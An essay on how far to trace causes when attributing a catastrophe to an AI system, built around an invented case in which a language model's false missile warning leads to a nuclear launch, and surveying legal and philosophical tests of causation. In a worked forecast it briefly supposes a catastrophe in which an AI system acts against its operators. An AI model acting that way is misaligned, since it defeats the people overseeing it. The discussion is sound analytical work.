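# How far to trace causes when attributing a catastrophe to an AI system

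## What it means to say that AI caused a catastrophe

To attribute a catastrophe to an AI system is to claim that the system caused it, or was at least among the causes that matter. Courts and accident investigators make such claims after a disaster, and forecasters make them in advance when they give a probability that AI will kill some very large number of people. Attribution is difficult because any event has many causes, and more so for AI products because several firms usually contribute to one before anybody uses it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how ordinary people judge such cases, describes a "dense causal web" from which the legal system has to select. Anyone who says "AI did it" has already made a selection, whether or not they could state the rule behind it. A cut-off is a rule for deciding which earlier events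 count as causes for a given purpose, and it is hard to find one that can be defended.

### The missile-warning case

Suppose that a company trains a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to interpret and produce text, and sells access to the model. A defence contractor builds the model into a missile-warning system, where it combines radar and satellite data and writes assessments for the staff on duty. One night the system falsely reports an incoming attack. The duty officer passes the report on, the country's leader orders a launch in reply, and a nuclear warhead destroys a city in the supposed attacker's country. Nobody involved wanted this, and the people who acted on the report believed it. Without the report, the leader would not have ordered a launch that night.

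The possible causes of the deaths go back well before the company made its sale. A chip firm designed the processors on which the company trained the model. Some years earlier, researchers published the paper that set out the model's basic design. Earlier still, two governments ran an arms race, without which there would have been no missiles to warn of or launch.

The case is invented, but parts of it are close to current plans. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, and that human operators interpret the data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has invited bids for something like the contractor's product, in a solicitation titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* that closed in September 2026. It describes AI software that would combine radar, satellite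 imagery and classified reports, display the result within five seconds, and send alerts with a confidence score to analysts or directly into automated workflows. It does not propose that software decide whether to launch, and in the invented case a person makes that decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety frameworks needed to manage it.

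False alarms of this sort happened before AI. On 9 November 1979, the North American command that watches for missiles reported a Soviet attack. The report reached the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to telephone President Carter when the warning turned out to be false. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the cause was apparently the routine testing of an overworked computer system.

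### The but-for test, chains and distance

The most common way to check whether an event caused an outcome is the but-for test, which counts the event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* attributes the test's appeal to the fact that people who assign blame care whether the act made any difference to the outcome. In *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court decision, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the method as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*).

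In the missile-warning case the instruction is easy to follow for the later events. Take away the false report, leave everything else alone, and the city survives. Put the report back and take away the officer's decision to pass it on, so that the leader hears nothing, and the city survives again. The same goes for the leader's order. For the company's sale the answer depends on a guess about what the contractor would have done instead. If the contractor would have dropped the project, or bought a rival's model that read the data correctly, then the sale passes too. (The test has known failures, chiefly where two causes were each enough to produce the harm.)

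These events also form a causal chain. In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis defines such a chain as a finite series of actual events in which each event after the first depends causally on the one before it, meaning that it would not have occurred without the earlier event. One event is a cause of another whenever a causal chain leads from the first to the second.

Lewis's definition counts slightly more things as causes than the but-for test does. Suppose the contractor would otherwise have bought a rival's model, which would have raised the same false alarm. The city would have burned either way, so the company's sale fails the but-for test. The sale still counts as a cause under Lewis's definition, because the report that the leader received depended on the sale, and the launch depended on that report. People who speak loosely of "tracing the causes back" usually check each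 link, as Lewis describes, without asking whether the whole outcome depended on the first one.

Events between the cause under discussion and the outcome are intermediate causes. If the question is whether the company caused the deaths, then the contractor's work, the false report, the officer's message and the leader's order all lie in between. Causes close to the outcome are proximal and causes far from it are distal, but both words are comparative. The officer's message is distal beside the leader's order and proximal beside the research paper. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, argues that proximity can be relative in this way and still be objective, and for events on a single chain that seems right: nobody's interests or opinions could put the research paper nearer to the explosion than the order to launch. What the ordering lacks is a mark on it where "near"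 ends and "far" begins. (The lawyer's phrase "proximate cause" sounds as if it supplied one, but it names a test for liability, and a fairly distant event can pass it.)

### Counterfactual ancestors

The but-for test has no such mark either. A counterfactual ancestor of the catastrophe is any earlier event or condition without which it would not have happened. The company's sale is one, and so is the invention of the transistor, since without transistors there would have been no processors, no language model and no report. Somebody else would probably have invented the transistor soon, but the following decades would then have gone differently in many small ways, and it is hard to believe that they would still have led to this company, this officer on duty and a false alarm on this particular night. By this test, the inventor and the inventor's parents qualify just as the company does.

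If everything necessary for an event counts as a cause, every event has a vast number of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causation lists some things that were probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, including oxygen in the air over England, timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII. If failures to act also count, another cause was the failure of Martian spaceships to help the Spanish. A criminal-law textbook gives an example from Genesis in *§ 14.03 Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*: "Mankind might still be in Eden, but for Adam's biting an apple." In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg uses the example of the Big Bang, which is "a cause of everything" but the cause of almost nothing. Baltimore (2011) discusses the philosophers' version of this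 complaint, which is aimed at Lewis, under the name "profligate causation".

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these helped to cause the crash, and so did their own causes, perhaps without end. The crash's causal history therefore includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. When one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks they agree about what happened but differ over which part of that history is most salient for some inquiry. That might be the most remarkable part, the part that someone could have remedied, or the most blameworthy part.

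A false alarm of a nuclear attack on the United States fits this account. Bomber crews at bases around the country started their engines and missile officers stood by for launch orders, before the warning centres compared their signals and concluded within minutes that no attack was under way. The error was later attributed in a Pentagon document to a 46-cent computer chip that "simply wore out", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. An engineer who has to prevent the next false alarm could sensibly name the chip as the cause, while a historian might name the policy that kept bombers minutes from take-off. Both were causal ancestors of the alert, and the engineer and the historian could agree on every fact about it.

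Journalists made the same kind of choice in 2026. That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military, which began planning at once, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes the language model as having nearly misled the country into a conflict. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst, who misidentified the cargo. The two descriptions do not contradict each other.

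Some choices of cause are still better than others. A court that ordered the transistor's inventor to compensate the city's survivors would be making a mistake, even if the judges found the transistor salient. Lewis deliberately set this matter aside, writing in his 1973 paper that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination", by which he meant the habits that lead people to promote one cause above the rest. Some theorists argue that because an effect has many causes, there is no real ranking of near and remote causes among them, but Abrams denies that this follows. It is disputed whether a good cut-off finds an existing division between causes or draws one for a purpose. On either view, the but-for test only identifies the candidates, and a second test is needed to choose among them.

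The simplest second test would be to count only the last cause. This would end the regress but give a useless answer. The last item on the chain is the warhead, so the leader, the officer, the contractor and the company would no longer count as causes. Every death by nuclear weapon would have the same cause, whether a government had planned the attack for years or a computer had raised a false alarm. A strict reader might not even stop at the warhead, since blast and heat come between the detonation and the deaths. One could instead stop at the last human decision, which would single out the leader. That rule is more plausible, but it depends on human decisions having some special importance beyond coming last, and its defender has to say what that importance is.

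### Two jobs for a cut-off

People want a cut-off for two different purposes, which are easy to confuse. The first is to assign responsibility after an event. Investigators then have a single history to examine, though parts of it may be hard to establish, and the candidates include particular people and firms that had duties and could have acted otherwise. Responsibility can be divided among them. An inquiry into the missile-warning case might put most of the blame on the leader and some on the contractor, and clear the company because it had told the contractor never to use the model this way.

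The second job is to decide, before anything has happened, which kinds of disastrous future a forecaster should count towards the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Biddle's article shows how much this decision can matter. It quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI exterminates humanity at over 10 percent. It contrasts that fear of rogue machines with the affair of the Chinese ship, in which humans directly supervised the language model. Hubinger's figure, as quoted, comes with no rule for deciding whether it includes a future in which such an affair leads to a war that kills everyone.

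Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help bring on a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots of the people in charge, speeding up escalation and overloading decision-makers with information. Each of these routes runs through a human decision, so a forecaster who traces causes back only to the last human decision will leave them all out. A forecaster who counts any war that would not have happened without an AI system will include them, but will also include wars in which the only AI involved was a program that rearranged a minister's diary and so changed who was in the room.

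Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to three mutually exclusive catastrophes this century: 2 percent to one in which an AI system acts against its operators, 3 percent to one in which people act on a false AI report, as in the missile-warning case, and 5 percent to one in which AI is only a remote cause. The forecaster's probability of AI-caused catastrophe is then 2 percent under a cut-off that stops at human decisions, 5 percent under one that reaches back to the false report, and 10 percent under the but-for test alone. Two people with exactly these beliefs could report figures that differ by a factor of five.

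A cut-off that suits a court may also be wrong for a forecaster, and vice versa. If the company in the missile-warning case did nothing blameworthy, a court has good reason to leave it out, but a forecaster estimating the danger of putting language models into warning systems has every reason to count the destroyed city. Now suppose the older software, the kind that woke Brzezinski, would have raised false alarms just as often. The new system then adds nothing to the total danger of war by false alarm, so a forecaster interested in added danger might leave such futures out. A court could still hold the contractor to account for the alarm its own system raised.

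## Deciding what the attribution is for

People trace the causes of a catastrophe to explain what happened, to blame somebody, to win compensation for the victims, to prevent another one, or to estimate how likely another one is. Each purpose can lead them to stop at a different event, so they have to choose the purpose before they choose a cut-off.

### The missile-warning case under five purposes

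The differences show once the missile-warning case has more detail. Suppose the ministry of defence had used older software for decades and replaced it with the contractor's system because the new one was faster. To save money, the ministry also removed a screen that showed the duty officer the raw radar data. On the night of the false alarm, that screen would have shown an empty sky, and the officer would not have passed the report on. Suppose also that an adviser urged the leader to wait ten minutes for word from a second radar station, and the leader refused.

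A historian explaining why the launch happened that night would probably name the false report. The missiles, the officer and the leader had all been in place for years without a launch, and the report was new.

Someone looking for a person to blame would pass over the report and ask who acted badly, given what they knew at the time. The obvious candidate is the leader, who ignored advice to wait.

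Attribution for compensation decides who should pay, and that need not be the person most at fault. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in a draft entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that employers often have to answer for their employees' wrongs, whether or not the employer contributed to them. If a law made suppliers of warning systems pay for any damage that followed a false alarm, however careful they were and whatever anyone did afterwards, the survivors' lawyers would concentrate on the contractor's delivery of the system. The leader's impatience would hardly matter to their claim.

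An engineer whose job is to prevent a recurrence would trace the causes back to the removal of the screen. A replacement is cheap and would catch false alarms from any software, whereas nobody can count on the next leader being more patient.

A forecaster who wants to know how much AI adds to the risk of war has little use for the details of one night. If the old software sent a false report up the chain of command once in forty years and the new system does so once in ten, the ministry's decision to change systems quadrupled the rate, so that decision is the event to name.

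Some of these answers would agree if the details were different. If the contractor had hidden test results showing frequent false alarms, for example, the person assigning blame and the survivors' lawyers might both name the contractor.

### How philosophers have explained the choice

John Stuart Mill discussed the habit of naming one cause among many in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). In one of his examples, a person eats a certain dish and dies of it. People say the dish caused the death, but it killed only in combination with the person's constitution, state of health and perhaps the weather. Mill thinks the real cause is all of these together, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" and withhold it from the others.

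Mill also says the dish seems special because eating it was an event and death soon followed, while the other conditions were states that could have lasted for years without killing anyone. This makes the event look more closely tied to the death than the states are, which he calls an illusion. By the same reasoning, the deaths in the missile-warning case depended as much on the missiles standing ready, which is a state, as on the false report.

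People do not always pick the latest event. They say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, although his absence neither created the enemy nor put the soldiers to sleep. If a chairman's casting vote passes a bill, they may call him the cause of everything that results from the new law because they want to insist on his responsibility, even though every other vote in favour contributed as much. Mill concludes that the choice of cause is "capricious", and that almost any condition can be called the cause "according to the purpose of our immediate discourse".

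"Capricious" seems too strong. If the choice follows the purpose, someone who knows the purpose can often predict the choice, as with the historian and the engineer above. But Mill does not give a rule for choosing a condition to suit a given purpose.

R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher of history, thought that "cause" has three meanings (Popa, 2016, *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*). In the first, to cause a person's free act is to give that person a motive for it, so a false report can cause a leader's order. In the second, used in practical work such as medicine, a cause is something people can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent its effect. In the third, one natural event brings about another, whether or not people can control it. Collingwood thought that mixing these meanings had caused much confusion. In *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*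 (1938, reprinted in 2014), he advised people to keep the word "cause" for motives and to talk of means and ends when they have practical control in mind.

In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, a chapter on explanation in history, William Dray describes a cause in Collingwood's practical sense as a "handle". Collingwood's examples include a mosquito bite that causes malaria, a damp room that makes books go mouldy, and a car that stops on a hill because of a loose cable. The hill and the cable both matter, but the driver sensibly names the cable because he can fix it and cannot flatten the hill. People who control different things will therefore name different causes. The ministry can put back the screen and the contractor can test the software more thoroughly, so each would be right, in this sense, to call its own omission the cause.

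Dray goes further, arguing that control over an outcome is sometimes enough to establish a cause, even if nobody can explain the connection. Florence Nightingale could have noticed that disease fell when her helpers cleaned a hospital and rose when they slackened. She would then have been justified in saying that dirt causes disease, though she knew nothing of germs. The argument is useful for language models because engineers often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. If the contractor found that withholding a certain kind of intelligence report from the system always stopped the false alarms, it would have found a cause worth acting on.

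Control is a poor guide for other purposes. The survivors of the destroyed city could not have prevented any of the events that led to the launch, so in Collingwood's practical sense the catastrophe had no cause for them. Collingwood accepted such results, and Popa quotes his remark that "for a mere spectator there are no causes". But a survivor who asks what caused the deaths usually wants to know who or what was responsible, and it would be strange to reply that the deaths had no cause.

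H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959), looked instead for whatever departs from the normal course of events. Honoré later summarised the approach in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, writing that the most persuasive explanations point to a condition that was abnormal or unexpected in its context, or to a deliberate act designed to bring the outcome about. This fits the historian's choice of the false report, but only if false reports are rare. If the system raised a false alarm every week and officers always caught it, the officer's failure to catch it would be the unusual event on the fatal night.

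Honoré distinguishes explanatory questions, such as "Why did the leader order a launch?", from what he calls attributive questions, such as "Do the deaths count as the contractor's doing?", which concern how far someone's responsibility extends. He also identifies a predictive use of "cause", which requires something like Mill's full set of conditions. Hart and Honoré nevertheless use the same criteria for explanatory and attributive questions. If a later abnormal event or deliberate act explains the harm, they do not treat the earlier actor as its cause.

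Honoré defends some such limit by arguing that people need it to regard their achievements as their own. When a student passes an exam, the parents, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant all made it possible. Without a limit, the success would belong to them as much as to the student. Critics answer that criteria suited to explanation need not suit responsibility, and that in civil cases these criteria can make someone pay for enormous losses after a moment's carelessness. The critics seem right about some cases. If a programmer's typing error produced the false report, the error might be the best explanation of the launch, but the death toll would be a very bad measure of what the programmer deserved.

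Mill denied that any single condition was the real cause, and Collingwood made control part of one meaning of "cause". For Lewis, the false report, the missing screen and the leader's order are all causes, and our interests decide only which of them we mention. This gives a judge little help, because the judge needs to know which interests ought to count.

### Causal minimalists and Michael Moore

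Courts in many countries first ask whether the defendant's act contributed to the harm, usually with the but-for test. They then ask whether it contributed in the right way for liability, which lawyers in English-speaking countries call the question of proximate cause. Hart and Honoré used the name "causal minimalists" for people who think only the first question is really about causation. Minimalists think judges who rule on proximate cause are making policy in causal language and would do better to make it openly.

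Honoré illustrates the proposal with a motorist who carelessly injures a pedestrian and a hospital that then gives the pedestrian the wrong treatment. A traditional court asks whether the bad treatment was so abnormal that it no longer counts as a consequence of the driving. The critics would ask directly whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of medical mistakes. Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, would put responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. In the missile-warning case, once a minimalist had established that the contractor's system contributed to the deaths, they would ask who should bear the risk of false alarms, and would not expect any further causal fact to settle that question.

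Some American lawyers went further. In the 1950s, Wex Malone observed that practical interests guide people when they single out "the cause" of an event, and concluded that causation was nothing more than that. This doesn't follow, because people use causal language in two ways, as Richard Wright explains in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2001). Sometimes they mean that something contributed to an outcome under the laws of nature, and sometimes that one contributing condition matters more than the others for a particular purpose. People's interests may determine which contributor they single out without determining what contributed. If nobody installed a rival firm's software, that software was not a cause of the launch, whatever the purpose of the attribution.

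Michael Moore, who wrote the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in the law, opposes both Malone's scepticism and the minimalists' more moderate view. He holds that responsibility must depend on a real causal relation, one that our purposes do not create. He argues from the aims of criminal law and of tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs. If justice requires courts to punish people in proportion to the harm they culpably cause, and to make wrongdoers repair the harm they cause to others, then courts have to find out who really caused what. A judge does not find this out by using "cause" as a label for the best balance of social interests.

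The label would also be useless as a reason. Suppose that a court says the contractor caused the deaths, and means only that the contractor has good insurance and ought to pay. When the contractor asks why it should pay, the court cannot answer "because you caused the deaths" without going round in a circle. (Moore also believes that causation comes in degrees and weakens along a chain, so the causal relation itself might supply a cut-off.)

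Gardner similarly objects to the minimalist slogan that proximate cause is a matter of policy and not of causation. The slogan offers a false choice, because one long-standing legal policy is to make responsibility depend on what people causally contributed. He adds that lawmakers can choose which kinds of contribution to penalise without choosing who made them, just as a club can admit only people over six feet tall without choosing anybody's height.

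Moore's argument is strongest where the aim is to blame or punish. It is weaker for compensation, because the law often requires payment from people who did not cause the harm, such as the employers in Gardner's example. Moore could reply that those rules are meant to spread risk, not to correct wrongs. He largely concedes the point when the aim is prevention. Legal economists, who think liability rules should encourage efficient behaviour, often say that an activity caused a harm if it made the harm more probable. Moore accepts that, given their aim, objecting that this is a poor account of what causation is would be beside the point.

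So purpose matters even on Moore's view, because it determines which relation an inquiry should look for. The facts then determine whether that relation holds. A minimalist could agree and still deny that judges who aim at justice will find any causal fact beyond contribution.

### Using a liability rule to prevent fires

The "first house rule", which American courts once applied to railway fires, is a good example of a cut-off that would mislead anyone who borrowed it for another purpose. As Moore describes in his entry, when a railway negligently let its engines throw out sparks and a whole town burned down, the railway had to pay only for the house or houses that the sparks lit directly, and not for houses that caught fire from those. The courts said they were protecting a young industry from claims that might have ruined it. The rule was hard on the other householders, but it was at least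 a sensible way to pursue that aim.

The rule would have been a terrible guide to fire prevention. Suppose a town has 200 houses worth $1,000 each, sparks have a 1 in 100 chance of burning it down in any year, and a mesh screen on the engines' chimneys would stop the sparks for $50 a year. If the sparks light one house directly, the railway's expected bill under the rule is $10 a year, so the screen looks like a waste of money. But the town's expected loss is $2,000 a year, forty times the cost of the screen. A fire officer who relied on the courts' list of what the sparks had caused would reject the most useful measure and might recommend wider gaps between the houses instead.

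People can also make the reverse mistake of inferring blame from the ability to prevent harm. Suppose one householder could have saved the town at no cost by moving a haystack away from the track. Under Posner's test, the householder would be responsible, which may be reasonable if the aim is to reduce fires at the lowest cost. But that would not show that the householder deserved blame for the railway's sparks.

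An inquiry into the missile-warning case could go wrong the way the fire officer did. If the law protected the ministry from lawsuits, investigators who began with a list of possible defendants might never hear about the missing screen. The people involved might not correct them, since the contractor would prefer to talk about the leader's impatience and the ministry would prefer to talk about the contractor's software. If investigators collect the evidence before they choose a purpose, each of these parties has a chance to argue for the purpose that leaves out its own role.

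## Finding every event the catastrophe depended on

Investigators have to list the causes of a catastrophe before they can choose among them. One systematic way to list them is to draw a causal graph, a diagram in which each node stands for something that could have gone differently, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. The graph comes with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one node in terms of the nodes that point to it. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew such graphs in the early 1920s, and economists developed the equations over the next two decades, as the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock recounts in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001).

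### Changing one node and recalculating

A simplified version of the missile-warning case needs six nodes, each with the value 1 if its event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Node | Event | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | The company sells its model to the contractor | Sale = 1 |
| Removal | The ministry removes the radar screen | Removal = 1 |
| Report | The system sends a false report | Report = Sale |
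| Message | The officer passes the report on | Message = Report and Removal |
| Order | The leader orders a launch | Order = Message |
| Destruction | A warhead destroys the city | Destruction = Order |

The first two equations record what happened. The fourth means that Message is 1 only if Report and Removal are both 1, since the screen would have exposed the error. The equations also have a direction, so changing the sale changes the report but not the reverse.

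To test a node, the investigator replaces its equation with the opposite value, keeps the other equations, and recalculates the remaining values. If Removal is set to 0, Sale and Report stay at 1, but Message, Order and Destruction fall to 0. The city survives, so the ministry's decision is a but-for cause. If Report is set to 0 instead, the company still makes its sale, but the system somehow stays silent that night, and the city again survives. All five events before the destruction pass the test.

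When people discuss what would have happened, they are often vague about what they are holding constant. Fumerton's *Moore, Causation, Counterfactuals, and Responsibility* (2003) gives the example of asking what would be happening in the Middle East if Jesse Jackson were US Secretary of State. A country that had appointed Jackson might also have had a different president, so the question has no clear answer until the speaker says what stays the same. "If the company had not sold its model" is just as unclear, because the company might have gone bankrupt, or a new law might have banned the sale and left the ministry with its old software. An investigator has to settle such points to write the equations.

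The equations can also be wrong. If the contractor would otherwise have bought a rival's equally faulty model, the graph needs a node for the rival's model, with the equation Rival = not Sale. The equation for the report then becomes Report = Sale or Rival. Without that node, the sale would wrongly pass the test. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that any finding about causes holds only relative to a causal model. They think people who disagree about a cause should argue about which causal model describes the world better.

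The test also finds only causes that somebody has put in the graph. The six nodes above don't include the arms race, the transistor or the leader's refusal to wait. Anyone who draws a graph small enough to use has therefore already applied a cut-off, perhaps without noticing.

### Where the but-for test misses a cause

Now suppose the ministry runs two warning systems from different contractors, and the leader will order a launch if either reports an attack. Both systems are faulty and send false reports at the same moment. Leaving out the steps in between, the equation is Launch = First or Second. If First is set to 0, Second is still 1 and the launch goes ahead, and the same is true if Second is set to 0 instead. Neither report is a but-for cause, so each contractor can truthfully say that the launch would have happened without its system's report.

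This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough for the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought such cases were no use for testing a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them. Courts cannot set such cases aside as easily. Dyrkolbotn's *A scalable approach to causal responsibility* describes a 1995 Florida case about a defective protective vest and a victim who died after two shots. Because of the first bullet, the vest's failure was not a but-for cause of the death. The court still treated the failure as a cause, because it would have been a but-for cause if nobody had fired that bullet.

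The but-for test also fails in cases of what philosophers call pre-emption, such as when the first system reports a minute before the second. The leader orders the launch on the first report, and the second arrives after the missiles have gone. The first report is still not a but-for cause, because without it the leader would have launched on the second. But the first report plainly caused the launch, and the second did not, because nobody acted on it.

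Lewis's causal chains handle some cases of pre-emption. If the first report had automatically switched off the second system, the first report on its way to the leader would have linked the first system to the launch. The report would have depended on the first system, and the launch would have depended on the report, because the second system would already have been off. There is no such link when the second report is already on its way, because at every stage before the launch, the second report would have led to the launch if the first had vanished.

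The actual launch depends on the first report only if a launch a minute later would have been a different launch. Lewis declined to distinguish events this finely in general. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the exact time of a victim's death depends on whether the victim had dinner, so by that standard dinner would be a cause of death.

### The NESS test

Many lawyers repair the but-for test with the NESS test, which counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Hart and Honoré described the idea first, and Richard Wright developed it in detail. Wright's *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021) reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do so once they know about it. It has three steps:

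1. List the relevant events that actually happened.
2. Find a set of them that was enough to guarantee the outcome.
3. Take the candidate out of the set. If the remaining events no longer guarantee the outcome, the candidate is a cause.

When both systems report at once, the first report is a sufficient set on its own. Without it, the set no longer guarantees a launch, so the first report is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second report a cause, so both contractors' systems contributed to the launch.

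Pre-emption is harder, because the late report was in one sense sufficient too. Once the second system had sent it, there was going to be a launch whatever the first system did. Halpern objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the test looks precise but does not define what makes a set of events sufficient. One answer, which the philosopher Sander Beckers develops in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), is to define sufficiency with structural equations and apply the test to one link at a time. The two systems then need a longer model:

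- First = 1 and Second = 1, since both systems send a false report.
- FirstUsed = First, since the leader acts on the first report if there is one.
- SecondUsed = Second and not FirstUsed, since the leader acts on the second report only if there was no earlier one.
- Launch = FirstUsed or SecondUsed.

In the actual case, FirstUsed is 1 and SecondUsed is 0. The first report was enough to make the leader act on it, and that was enough for the launch, so an unbroken path of NESS causes connects the first system to the launch. The second report could have caused the launch only through SecondUsed, which is 0, so it was not a cause.

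Tracing the path in this way creates a new problem, which Beckers illustrates with two assassins in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023). In a missile-warning version, the first system works properly and stays silent, and the leader launches on the second system's false report. The leader would have ignored that report if an earlier one had arrived, so the first system's silence and the false report together guaranteed that the leader would act on the report, though neither would have done so alone. Under the NESS test, the first system therefore counts as a cause of the launch, even though it was the only one that worked properly.

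Beckers avoids this with an extra condition. A candidate does not count as a cause if its alternative would also have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. If the first system had sent a false report, that report would have led to the launch through some of the same nodes, so the system's silence does not count. In the earlier case, the early report still counts as a cause and the late one still does not.

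### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but let the investigator freeze parts of the story while applying it. They have published more than one version, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes theirs as the most influential definition of its type, judging by citations. The simplest version comes from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015):

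1. The candidate and the outcome must both have happened.
2. The investigator may freeze any other nodes at the values they actually had. Changing the candidate must then change the outcome.
3. If the candidate is a combination of events, no smaller combination may pass the second step.

Suppose the second report arrives too late. The leader never acted on it, so the investigator may freeze SecondUsed at 0. Changing First to 0 then makes FirstUsed 0 and prevents the launch, so the first report is a cause. The second report is not a cause, because the leader had already acted on the first one, and no permitted freeze would make changing Second to 0 prevent the launch.

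Suppose the two reports arrive together in the short model with a single equation. Changing only one report has no effect, no matter what the investigator holds fixed, but changing both prevents the launch. The pair is therefore the cause, and each report is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to one of these parts.

The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition often agree. *AUDITA* (2026), a study of how to attribute harm in teams of autonomous AI agents, proves that both pick out the same events in simple models where the harm follows directly from the candidate events and no event can prevent it. They can disagree in more complicated cases, such as those with back-up systems.

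One objection to freezing is that it can require the investigator to imagine something the equations rule out. In the late-report case, the investigator has to imagine that the first report never came but the second did, and that the leader still ignored it. Dyrkolbotn calls such changes "miracles" and argues that they make people count too many causes. He would allow them in a check for pre-emption but not in the search for causes itself.

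Beckers gives an example in which the definition does count too much. One man loads a gun for a second man, who decides not to fire. A third man, who would have held back if the second had fired, then shoots the prisoner. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, loading the unused gun is part of a cause of the prisoner's death. Similarly, a ministry might install faulty software at one warning station but never switch the station on, relying instead on a second station, which sends a false alarm that leads to a launch. Switching on the first station and removing its faulty software would together have prevented the launch, but neither change would have been enough alone. The definition therefore counts the software as part of a cause, although it never ran.

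This method can also count too few events as causes. Beckers takes an example from a review by Rosenberg and Glymour, in which the leader of an obedient gang orders the members to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been fatal. If the leader had held back, nobody would have fired, so under this method the leader alone is a cause and the others are not even parts of one. Rosenberg and Glymour found this result "morally intolerable". A team of AI agents that copied a false alarm from a lead agent would have the same structure.

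The choice of nodes can change the answer even when everybody agrees about the facts. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that had two sufficient causes, lightning and an arsonist's match, and the same problem arises with two simultaneous false reports. Suppose an expert for the second contractor adds a node called SecondAlone, which is 1 only if the second system reports and the first does not. The equation for the launch becomes Launch = First or SecondAlone, which gives the same outcome as before for every combination of reports. But SecondAlone was 0 because both systems reported. With that value frozen, the launch depends only on the first report, so the second report is no longer even part of a cause.

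Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of nodes useful, because the nodes express what the investigator cares about. In a lawsuit, though, it would be a reason to ask who drew the graph. It also makes a formal definition less likely to settle a dispute between suppliers by itself, although the graph at least makes the expert's choice visible. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of cause is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

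Neither repair solves the original problem. Any event the outcome depended on passes the Halpern–Pearl definition and Beckers's version of NESS as well as the but-for test, so the transistor is still on the list. The repairs mainly add causes that the but-for test missed.

### Chains that do not carry causation to the end

Anyone who checks a causal chain only link by link assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. Lewis's definition of causation guarantees transitivity.

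Hitchcock argues against the assumption with a case from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder breaks loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and once it had fallen, the hiker would not have survived without ducking. Both of these claims are true, but it would be absurd to say that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive.

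The equations are Fall = 1, Duck = Fall, and Survival = Duck or not Fall. If the boulder does not fall (Fall = 0), the hiker does not duck and survives anyway. Ducking saved the hiker only from a danger the boulder had created. Lewis replied that the boulder did cause the hiker's survival, and that we are reluctant to admit this because boulders generally kill people. Most people will find his claim harder to believe than the claim that causation is not always transitive.

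Hitchcock uses "active routes" instead of chains. A route from one event to another is active if the second event depends on the first when everything in between on other routes is held fixed. In the model above, the boulder has no active route to the hiker's survival. It gains one if we add a node for the boulder's position a metre from the hiker's head. Holding that node fixed means imagining that the boulder never fell but is still about to hit the hiker, who has had no warning. Hitchcock excludes the node because nobody takes that possibility seriously. That is reasonable, but it means his method also relies on a judgement about which possibilities matter.

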